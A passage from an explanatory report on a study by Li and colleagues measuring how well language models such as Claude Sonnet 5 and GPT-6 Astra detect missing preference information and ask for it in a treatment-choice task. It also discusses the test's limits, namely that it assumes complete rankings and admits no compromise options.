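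The models did better with clearer instructions. On half of the problems, Li and colleagues also spelled out what an answer had to contain, which raised the share of pairs that Claude Sonnet 5 got right from 74 to 82 per cent. When they also asked for evidence, such as a suitable action under each possible ranking, the share rose to 89 per cent. For GPT-6 Astra, the corresponding figures were 86, 89 and 95 per cent. In a separate comparison in which the required content was already clear, reminding the models that they could ask or propose a change made little difference. Asking for evidence may have helped because writing out the action for each possible ranking makes a model check whether the missing information matters.

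Like most elicitation methods, the test assumes that the person has a complete ranking. Li and colleagues hid some comparisons from that ranking, so a question could always uncover the answer. A model that applied the same rule to a patient who truly cannot rank Surgery and Drug would keep asking, because the test has no option to leave the choice to the patient. The test also doesn't allow for compromises. If it accepted only a treatment that was best at every weight, it would mark a model wrong for recommending Combined to limit the patient's regret.
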